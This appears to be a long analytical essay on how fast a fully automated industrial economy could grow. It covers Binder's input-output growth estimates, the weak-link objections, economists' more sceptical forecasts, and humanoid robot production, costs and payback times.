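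The number of robots nearby also affects how much labour each one needs. On a university campus, one worker can look after dozens and reach any of them in minutes. In a suburb with three robots, the same worker would spend most of the day waiting or travelling. This would help explain how a robot can succeed on campuses without spreading everywhere, though Lee's account is too brief to confirm it.

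### Weak links

A lunch delivery requires a robot to carry the food and a person to free the robot when it gets stuck. Economists call such tasks complements, because doing more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. The tasks that machines can't do become weak links, which limit output however cheap the other tasks become.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this idea central to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Even with unlimited machines, output can't exceed

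$$Y_{\max} = L \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $s$ is the share of tasks left to people and $L$ is what the same people would produce if they did every task themselves. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. It is zero if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and below one if tasks are complements.

If people still do one task in 20 and tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, output can rise at most 20-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the limit is 400-fold. When tasks are complements, the ones left to people always limit output, but the limit can be very high if few are left.

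A more recent paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suggests that growth could still accelerate very slowly because of weak links. They fitted a model to the history of automation in the United States and projected it forward. In the projection, output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. The gains are small because people improve slowly at their tasks, which limits how much the tasks done by machines can add to output.

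The 20-fold ceiling and the 4 per cent gain are compatible. The ceiling is how far output could eventually rise once machines do 19 tasks in 20, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast an economy moves in that direction if the past is a good guide. Their forecast is less reliable for an AI system that could soon do all remote work, because such a system would depart from past trends.

### One task in 20

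Binder uses the same logic to answer the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 can take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By then, he expects, engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks too.

Binder's arithmetic is right, and his assumption of fixed proportions is the most cautious one in the economists' model. But one in 20 is optimistic. By his classification, a third of the labour in a self-expanding industrial economy needs movement and manual skill. If machines could do all the other work but none of this, output could only triple.

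His argument also assumes that freed workers can get to the remaining tasks and stay busy with them. Lee objects that these tasks are scattered. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of work that its robots can't do, the person has to be there. An accountant who lost her job in Ohio can't do that work unless she moves to the mine and learns how.

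Waiting time can be included in Binder's sum. If people do a share $s$ of the original work and are busy for a fraction $u$ of their paid time, output can grow by a factor of

$$G = \frac{u}{s}$$

before it needs more workers. With one task in 20 left and workers who are always busy, $G$ is 20. If they are on site all day but busy only a tenth of the time, keeping up the original output takes half of the original workforce, and the room for growth shrinks to twofold. In Lee's example of 1 per cent, a worker who had to stand by for a whole shift to do 1 per cent of the work would save no labour at all.

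How much this matters depends on how the economy grows. If a mine doubles its robots, the same technician may just be busy twice as often, in which case much of Binder's room returns. If the company instead builds a second mine far away, it needs a second technician. Cable networks grow in this second way, by adding poles in more places, whereas factories can grow by getting bigger.

### Fewer people on site

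Companies can recover some of the lost capacity by moving work to remote operators. An operator in a shared pool can help a robot in Chile and then one in Texas a minute later, as Waymo's agents do with cars in different cities. Remote operators can make decisions and direct tasks that a machine on site can physically perform, but they can't repair a broken cable in a crawl space that no robot fits into.

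Engineers can also redesign equipment so that fewer tasks require a person. The table shows how much such changes could help, starting from Binder's one task in 20 and adding one change at a time. The shares and busy times are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Workers needed for the original output | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| All workers always busy | 5% of the original workforce | 20-fold |
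| All on site, busy 10% of the time | 50% | 2-fold |
| Half the work moved to remote operators, busy 50% of the time | 30% | 3.3-fold |
| Redesign removes half of the remaining on-site work | 17.5% | 5.7-fold |
| On-site workers cover several places, busy 40% of the time | 8% | 12-fold |

Sharing workers between sites makes the biggest difference, but it is possible only if a robot can wait for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck will pull off the freeway safely if no remote specialist answers its request. When a machine can stop without causing damage, a technician can schedule the repair and visit several machines on one trip. A steel furnace or a chemical plant may not be able to wait, so they would probably keep people close by. Spare machines would help there, since one could take over while another waited for repair.

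The room for growth also determines how much time engineers would have to automate the last tasks. If output doubled every year, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, room for twofold growth would last one year and room for 12-fold growth more than three and a half years. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee expects companies to keep choosing simpler robots that do 90 per cent of a task cheaply and to have people do the rest, such as bringing the box of parts. But if those people became the main limit on growth, their wages would rise, making it more profitable to build robots to replace them.

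## How fast could automated industry reproduce itself?

If robots took over those last tasks, a shortage of workers would no longer hold industry back, because factories could build more robots. Output would then grow only as fast as factories, mines and power plants could be used to build more of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this limit, now called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

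### An economy with one product

Suppose that an economy makes a single product, which serves both as raw material and as equipment. Each unit of yearly output uses up $a$ units as inputs and ties up $b$ units of equipment, and a share $d$ of the equipment wears out each year. An economy that makes $x$ units a year therefore uses up $ax$ of them and needs another $dbx$ to replace worn-out equipment. To grow at a rate $g$, it also has to add $gbx$ of new equipment. If it reinvests everything, these three uses account for all of its output:

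$$x = ax + dbx + gbx, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{1-a}{b} - d$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, half of the output is left after inputs, which is enough to add new equipment equal to 83 per cent of the existing stock each year. If 8 per cent of the stock wears out each year ($d = 0.08$), the growth rate $g$ is about 0.75 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by $g$, or about 11 months.

Real economies grow far more slowly because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

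### An economy with many products

A real economy can't turn cement into electric motors, so the calculation has to follow each product separately. The equation keeps the same form:

$$(I - A - dB)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

Here $x$ lists how much each industry produces. $A$ gives the amount of every product that each industry uses up per unit of output, $B$ gives the equipment it ties up per unit of output, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $x$ unchanged. The left side is the amount of each product left after inputs and replacements, and the right side is the amount needed for the economy to grow at the rate $g$. A solution is a mix of industries that can all expand together, with no product running short or piling up. If the industries all depend on each other, only one such mix exists, and its growth rate is the fastest that $A$ and $B$ allow.

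An industry that needs a lot of equipment can slow down the whole economy, even if it is fairly small. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of machinery uses 20 cents of machinery and 30 cents of electricity, and ties up 50 cents of equipment. Making a dollar's worth of electricity uses 10 cents of electricity and ties up $2 of equipment. All the equipment is machinery, and 8 per cent of it wears out each year. In the solution, the economy produces a third as much electricity as machinery, and $g$ is 0.61. Power stations hold 57 per cent of the equipment but produce only a quarter of the output. If power stations needed half as much equipment, $g$ would rise to 0.88.

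### Binder's estimate for the United States

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder fills in these tables with official American data. His main source is the government's input-output table for 2017, which records what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast they wear out, and how many hours a week factories run. Binder recounts that Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was off by only a couple of percentage points.

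Binder then replaces the workers with robots and computers, which the economy has to build like any other equipment. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For the computers, he uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion operations a second. By that estimate, one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers, and it costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre.

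The table shows his revised results from May 2026. He had made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. In the "tenfold costs" column, robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing.

| How fully factories use their equipment | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central costs | Growth per year, tenfold costs | Doubling time, central | Doubling time, tenfold |
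|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Day and night, with normal stops for maintenance ("emergency") | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

Binder's central figure is the emergency rate of 0.788 a year, at which output doubles in about ten and a half months. He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows of the table, since robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people. Running machines harder may wear them out faster, but he finds this would lower the emergency rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

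Building robots hardly slows the economy down because they are a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4 per cent of output and data centres are 0.5 per cent, compared with almost a fifth for construction and 17 per cent for machinery.

The tenfold case is a good test of the robot's price, but a weaker test of the cost of computing. The estimate for the brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and if the true figure were a hundred times higher, each server would replace only one or two workers. Current AI prices are also high. Even in the cheaper direct mode, Astra cost about $3 for each simulated task it completed, while a person paid $30 an hour would earn less than 50 cents in the time most of those tasks take. But the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so the cost of computing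 may be more of a problem for the first automated factories than for later ones.

### How much goes to consumption

The von Neumann rate applies only if nobody takes anything out of the economy for their own use. The next table starts from the emergency rate and makes one deduction at a time, ending with consumption.

| Added to the model | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
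| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference. To estimate it, Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is then

$$g_c = \frac{r - \rho}{\eta}$$

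where $r$ is the maximum growth rate, $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Values of about 0.1 for $\rho$ and 1.5 for $\eta$ reproduce his figures. If people feared a catastrophe, $\rho$ would be higher, and they would consume more now and invest less.

A single planner is a poor description of rival countries and companies. Suppose that two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting all their output, but one does so and the other reinvests only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Binder therefore expects competition to push up investment. His August 2026 article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The goods and services going to people would also double every 20 months.

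### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy instead produces mostly services and consumer goods. Machinery makes up only 1.1 per cent of its output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, and primary metals make up 0.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 industries. The model determines which industries expand at each moment, and in the basic version people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy can redirect existing output to them. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines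 within a few years, while the economy's total output takes several years to double.

The four-year estimate for electricity already includes some construction delay. Without it, the model gives 2.4 years if every plant runs day and night, or 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours. Scrapping offices and shops for parts would save at most a few months, because most of what exists is either in use or, like housing, wouldn't help build factories.

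He also works through a simpler case, in which investors put a fixed share $i$ of today's output into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. The time until the new economy is as large as the old one is

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{i}\right)$$

where $k$ is the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. With $g = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, it takes 4.5 years if investors contribute 13 per cent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and other physical capital. It takes 8.7 years if they contribute 1 per cent and 12.5 years if they contribute 0.1 per cent. Even a very small investment gets there in the end because the robot economy does most of the growing itself.

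People might not feel richer during the first few years. Investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom.

### Could the doublings get faster?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start from a similar figure. They estimate that robots, and the factories that make them, could at first double about once a year. But they expect later doublings to be faster because of Wright's law, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. If the time needed to copy the robot economy fell in the same way, by a share $l$ per doubling, the next doubling after $n$ earlier ones would take

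$$T_n = T_0(1 - l)^n$$

The table starts from a first doubling of one year and shows two illustrative rates of learning.

| Doublings completed | Growth so far | Next doubling if $l$ = 20% | Years elapsed | Next doubling if $l$ = 10% | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 0 | 12 months | 0 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 4 months | 3.4 | 7 months | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 6 weeks | 4.5 | 4 months | 6.5 |
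| 18 | 262,144-fold | 1 week | 4.9 | 8 weeks | 8.5 |

At 20 per cent, the doublings get short so quickly that any number of them would take less than five years in total. Something would have to stop the growth long before then, because 18 doublings would turn a million robots into 262 billion.

Wright's law also may not carry over so neatly. It describes costs, and much of the historical fall in costs came from using less labour, which a robot economy has already replaced. When Binder repeated his calculation with older American tables, he found that the von Neumann rate had more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers had learned to save labour by using more equipment, which makes an economy slower to copy itself. Old industries also learn slowly because they have already produced so much. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that the best iron and aluminium plants use only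 about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that this has barely changed in decades.

Learning would probably speed up the production of robots much more than the production of the metal and electricity that go into them, because robots are new. Redesigning production might help more. Binder estimates that an economy using only existing or older methods could double every four to eight months if it chose those methods to suit robots. It would not need offices or driver's cabs, and it could build cheap equipment that wears out sooner, since making a machine last 30 years adds little value when output doubles every year.

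Davidson and Hadshar argue that the time automated industry takes to reproduce itself could eventually fall as low as days or weeks, partly because whole organisms can copy themselves that quickly. A commenter on their article cites duckweed, a small floating plant that can double within a day or two, as evidence that no physical law requires solar panels to take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

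Duckweed shows that fast copying is possible, but not that a copy could do useful industrial work. As Binder observes, even the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. He instead tested the limit by designing a very light solar power system meant to last one year. He found that the system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. This supports Davidson and Hadshar for energy, although the design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder leaves open whether robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could double as quickly.

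### What the model takes for granted

The model starts when machines can do every job in industry. They cannot yet, and the model does not help predict when they will. Vasco Grilo makes this point in a comment on an interview with Binder (Grilo 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). He thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

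Slow or fragile robots would change the model's results less than robots that can't do some tasks at all. A $30,000 robot that gets a tenth as much done costs about as much per job as a $300,000 robot, so the tenfold case already covers slow robots. It nearly covers fragile ones too, because robots that wore out completely every two months, instead of losing 15 per cent of their value a year, would cost roughly seven to ten times as much to keep in service. But if robots can't do a task at any speed, people still have to do it, and such tasks again become weak links that limit output.

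The model uses fixed input recipes, so a steel mill always needs the same amounts of ore, power and machinery per tonne. This probably makes the estimate too low in the long run, because companies would find better methods, but early on it could make the estimate too high. Leontief's steel forecast held up while American industry switched from weapons back to civilian goods, but companies had made most of those goods before the war. In Binder's economy, the share of machinery rises 16-fold, and companies new to building machines may need more inputs than today's average machine builder, even if robots do the work.

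Averages can also hide scarce items. The "machinery" industry includes both simple conveyor belts and very precise tools that only one or two companies can make. Using more categories did not lower Binder's estimate of the emergency rate, which is 0.71 with 71 industries and 0.79 with 398. But the extra detail is mostly in what industries buy. The data on equipment needs cover only about 70 groups, and each of the 398 industries is given its group's average. A chip factory therefore appears to need no more equipment per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry. This matters for the objection that chips will be the real bottleneck.

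Shortages matter more during the transition than in the long run. Once the economy has the right mix, it makes enough of everything by definition, but until then a single missing component can hold up a whole factory. Neither version of the table is detailed enough to show such shortages. Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling of electricity could therefore be optimistic, even if his long-run rate is about right.

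### Who would buy the output?

In Binder's economy, most of what factories make goes to other factories. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that this can't last, because people are the final customers for everything. If owners spent all their income on more equipment, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving idle factories much like China's empty cities.

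This argument is partly persuasive as a prediction about ordinary companies. A company builds a factory because it expects to sell the output, and it would stop if it saw no customers. But output may be able to grow a lot before demand limits it. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is more than three doublings, or at least seven years at the rate that allows for consumption. However, poor people can't buy houses merely because factories could build them, so this demand depends on who owns the machines and how the owners share the proceeds.

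Governments can also be the final customer. A state that fears its neighbour may want more drones, and more factories to make them, even if no consumer benefits. The objection is therefore a reason to expect slower growth in a peaceful world, or growth that goes to different uses, but not a physical limit.

### Would governments allow it?

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that existing institutions could survive such growth. China grew at about 10 per cent a year for a long time, but it started poor and was catching up. The foundation compares faster growth in a rich country to accelerating a car from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which a driver could not survive, though the driver could survive going from 0 to 60 in that time.

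Binder accepts that regulation will slow the expansion of automated industry but thinks stopping it is very hard. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another, and if the United States refuses the robots, China will gain a far larger industrial base. The programme notes for his interview on Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describe restraint as "unstable" under competition.

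This argument is stronger for the large industrial powers than for other countries. Binder writes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but the transition he describes starts from the United States, which already makes nearly every kind of product. A small country that welcomed robots would have to import machine tools and chips for years, and the exporting countries could refuse to sell them. If the few governments that control those supplies agreed to hold back, they could delay all other countries, though it is hard to know how long such an agreement would last.

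Delay also matters more when an economy can grow faster. A rule that holds back every new power plant by two years has little effect on an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, but an economy that could double every year would miss two doublings.

### Objections from growth theory

The foundation wrote its critique before Binder's series and aimed it at models in which AI also does research and discovers new technology, so some of its arguments don't apply to Binder's model. For example, the foundation cites evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, with the productivity of American research halving every 13 years. Binder's model includes no research, so this decline can't slow its growth. The evidence does count against Davidson and Hadshar's faster doublings, which depend on continual improvement.

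Another argument is that increasing returns to scale in one business may not add up across the economy. A growing pizzeria may become more efficient, but people eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't help much with making hamburgers. This argument doesn't affect Binder either, since he assumes that doubling all the inputs exactly doubles the output.

The foundation's more serious objection is to that assumption. In the simplest model of unlimited growth, a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by exactly 1 per cent. If it raised output by even slightly less, growth would eventually fade. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Binder's model also relies on it, and meets it because nothing in the model is in fixed supply once robots have replaced workers. In reality, land, good ore and sites for power plants are limited.

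How soon would it matter? In the one-product economy, the growth rate of capital would become

$$g = \frac{1-a}{b}\,K^{\alpha-1} - d$$

where $K$ is the size of the capital stock compared with its starting size. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, growth falls from 0.75 to 0.58 once capital has grown tenfold and to 0.34 after a thousandfold. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, it falls to 0.34 after only tenfold growth. The foundation is right that such growth can't go on forever, but an economy could fall well off the knife edge and still double every two years for quite a while. The important question is how scarce land and natural resources really are, and growth theory alone can't answer it.

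The foundation also argues that each additional machine worker would add less than the one before, just as Qatar's nearly unlimited supply of migrants keeps their wages low. That would be true if only the number of robots grew, but Binder's economy expands its factories too.

The foundation thinks AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time, but struggles to imagine growth staying at 30 per cent a year. Binder's slowest emergency case, with consumption included, is a little above that, at about 38 per cent.

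### Why economists forecast much slower growth

Most economists' forecasts are lower still. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates that AI will raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which calculates the gain for the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In an article for Fortune (2024), he puts the share at 4.6 per cent and the saving at about 14 per cent, which gives roughly his result. With the extra investment that AI would attract, he expects GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 per cent higher after ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

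Binder objects that this holds AI at its 2023 level for a decade. That seems fair, because the 14 per cent comes from studies of the tools available at the time, and Acemoglu dismissed the language models of 2024 as gimmicks for many kinds of work. But better numbers would not fully close the gap. If AI affected every task and cut its cost by 90 per cent, the same multiplication would give a single gain of about 90 per cent. The calculation cannot represent factories that build their own workforce and grow again the next year. Acemoglu's method suits a technology that makes existing workers somewhat more productive, which is what he expects AI to be.

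Binder argues that the usual forecasts of slow growth amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen. A recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, partly tests this. It polled 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was annual US economic growth of 2.5 per cent, above the usual baseline forecasts of 1.7 to 2.0 per cent.

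When asked to assume that AI progressed rapidly and outdid people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of about 4 per cent a year, at which an economy takes almost 18 years to double. They disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive, so at least some of the scepticism is about economics.

Part of the difference comes from what people measure. Binder counts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, and does not convert it into GDP. When a product becomes very cheap, it counts for less in GDP, however much of it factories make. The production of machinery could therefore double several times while GDP grew much more slowly, especially if people spent most of their money on things that only other people can provide.

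The survey's rapid scenario also assumes that machines can do "many" physical tasks, whereas Binder assumes they can do all of them. Growth of 4 per cent would be a reasonable guess if people still had to do a fifth of the work in mines, factories and building sites. But if machines could do all of it, that forecast would be very hard to reconcile with the input-output tables, unless people chose to invest little or governments stopped them from building.

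## Manufacturing robots and the chips that run them

Binder's model economy can build as many humanoid robots as it needs for $30,000 each. In 2026 real factories made only tens of thousands of them, and Binder put their current price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Specialised machines are far more common. More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026). MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the country produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025 but only 12,800 humanoids.

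### Counting humanoids

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 7,000 sold in 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 that year, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure.

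Estimates for the first half of 2026 are larger but no closer together. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments above 22,000, and Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives the same figure in the trade paper DIGITIMES. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two other counts alongside Counterpoint's, one of 19,100 and one from a Chinese industry alliance of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, which brought the year's total above 38,000.

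Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each organisation counts. A company can make robots for its own testing without selling any. "Humanoid" is also a loose term. Galbot ranks third in Counterpoint's list, although its S1 model for factories is a pair of arms on a wheeled base. The counts are closer for the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and six months to make the next 10,000. For roughly the same six months, Counterpoint reports 9,700 shipments, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 8,400.

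Most buyers don't use humanoids to replace manual workers. By Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60 per cent of the robots shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data, and another 19 per cent served or guided customers. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, a total of about 4,000 robots. TechNode classes more than 70 per cent as "industrial and commercial", but that category could include robots rented out for shows. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

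Some humanoids work on production lines. In June, eight AgiBot robots loaded and unloaded a tablet production line around the clock for six days. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took a week or two. AgiBot's head of supply chain told China Daily that the main limit on adoption was finding profitable uses, not manufacturing capacity. So companies can currently make more humanoids than they can usefully employ. That fits Cotra's view that software is the larger obstacle, though clumsy hands would also limit the work a robot could do.

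### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla has the most ambitious production plans, but it has missed most of its earlier targets. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Sherwood News' *Tesla's mission-critical Optimus project is reportedly falling behind* gives a lower target of 5,000 and describes Tesla's progress toward it.

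| Period | Target | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 to 10,000 in the year | Hundreds, many without hands or forearms |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Start production later in the year | A few dozen a week, in small test batches |
| August 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of the year | Several hundred a week |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, at least a year away | Not disclosed |

The weekly figures for 2026 come from *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. In October Tesla announced that it had started production on its line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla's results left the entry for Optimus capacity blank. A million a year is about 20,000 a week, so 400 a week would be 2 per cent of the line's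 planned output. By December Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Tesla did raise output about tenfold within a few months, but it uses most of the early robots for testing and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what he calls the Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, building 20,000 would take almost a year. Musk does not expect deliveries to other companies until about the end of 2027.

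Musk blames the slow start on the novelty of the parts. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, he said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how fast Tesla can build it. Lambert reports misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at higher volumes. According to 易, the hands remain the hardest part, while Tesla has largely settled the design of the other mechanical systems.

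### What goes into a humanoid

The table divides Binder's $30,000 among the main parts of a robot with 28 joints outside its hands. The amounts illustrate roughly what each part would have to cost, and no manufacturer has published them as its own costs.

| Part | Budget | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|
| 28 joints, at $500 each | $14,000 | Precision gears and screws, magnets |
| Two hands | $6,000 | Tiny custom gears, short working life |
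| Computer | $3,000 | Advanced chips |
| Cameras, force and balance sensors | $2,000 | Force sensors; cameras are plentiful |
| Battery, 2 kilowatt-hours | $300 | Little, since cars use far more |
| Frame, wiring, assembly and testing | $4,700 | Mostly time for testing |

The joints cost the most because each one needs several precise parts. An electric motor turns fast with little force, but a knee has to turn slowly with a lot of force. Many rotating joints therefore use a strain-wave gear, in which a thin, flexible toothed ring rolls around inside a rigid one and moves only a little with each turn of the motor. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan long led this market, and Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive now compete with it. If a leg needs a straight push, designers can use a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers that share the load. Makers have to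 grind the threads very accurately, and until recently they sold these screws mainly to small markets such as aircraft and machine tools.

Other parts come from much larger industries. Chinese and Korean companies make batteries for millions of cars, and phone suppliers make cameras by the billion. Many firms make suitable motors, although the strongest motors use magnets with scarce ingredients. A robot maker can buy a computer module from Nvidia or design its own chip, as Tesla does.

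A million humanoids with 28 joints each would need 28 million sets of motors and gears or screws. If the 556,000 industrial robots that China made in 2025 had six joints each, they needed about 3.3 million sets. Tesla's single production line would therefore need more than eight times as many, not counting those for the robots' fingers. Binder's model relies on industry averages, so it can't show a shortage of this kind.

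Suppliers are already expanding. AgiBot says that car-parts makers and listed companies made up about 60 per cent of the suppliers it added last year. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, is cutting 3,460 jobs and betting €400 million on humanoids, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The car industry makes tens of millions of gearboxes a year, which shows that precise parts can be made in large volumes. The expansion needs new grinding machines and people who can set them up, so it will probably take years, though not decades.

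### How far could the price fall?

Wright's law gives a rough idea of how much production it would take to make a humanoid cheap. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a share $l$, the cost after $N$ robots is

$$C = C_0(1-l)^{\log_2(N/N_0)}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost when makers have built $N_0$. Take a starting cost of $100,000 and 50,000 robots built so far, close to Counterpoint's total for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

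| Cost reduction per doubling | Doublings needed to reach $30,000 | Robots built by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.4 | 2.1 million |
| 15% | 7.4 | 8.5 million |
| 10% | 11.4 | 140 million |

The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for humanoids that can do factory work. TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If shipments grew at a steady rate, makers would have built about 1.1 million by the end of 2030 and would reach 2.1 million around the start of 2032. At the 10 per cent learning rate, reaching $30,000 would still take much longer.

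Mature parts could slow the fall in cost further. Batteries and aluminium frames are already cheap because they are made in huge quantities for other uses, and a few million robots would barely add to that production. If $20,000 of the starting cost hardly changed, the other $80,000 would have to fall to $10,000. Even at 20 per cent per doubling, that would take 32 million robots. Redesigning the robot with fewer joints or moving production from small workshops to automated lines could cut the cost much sooner. Unitree launched its small G1 humanoid at just $16,000, but the G1 is the robot that struggled with a paint roller and overheated on the building site.

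### How quickly would a robot pay for itself?

Binder's payback time of six weeks, or 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour, assumes that the robot matches a person's speed, never stops and needs no maintenance or supervision. The next table removes these assumptions one at a time. It counts maintenance at half the purchase price per year, and one supervisor, also paid $30 an hour, for every ten robots.

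| Added assumption | Net saving per hour of the week | Time to pay back $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | 6 weeks |
| Half human speed | $15.00 | 12 weeks |
| Available 60% of the time | $9.00 | 20 weeks |
| Maintenance | $7.29 | 25 weeks |
| Supervision | $4.29 | 42 weeks |

Half speed is realistic for now. The founder of the Chinese robot maker UBTech, quoted by MERICS, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Even so, a machine that pays for itself in ten months would be an excellent investment for most factories.

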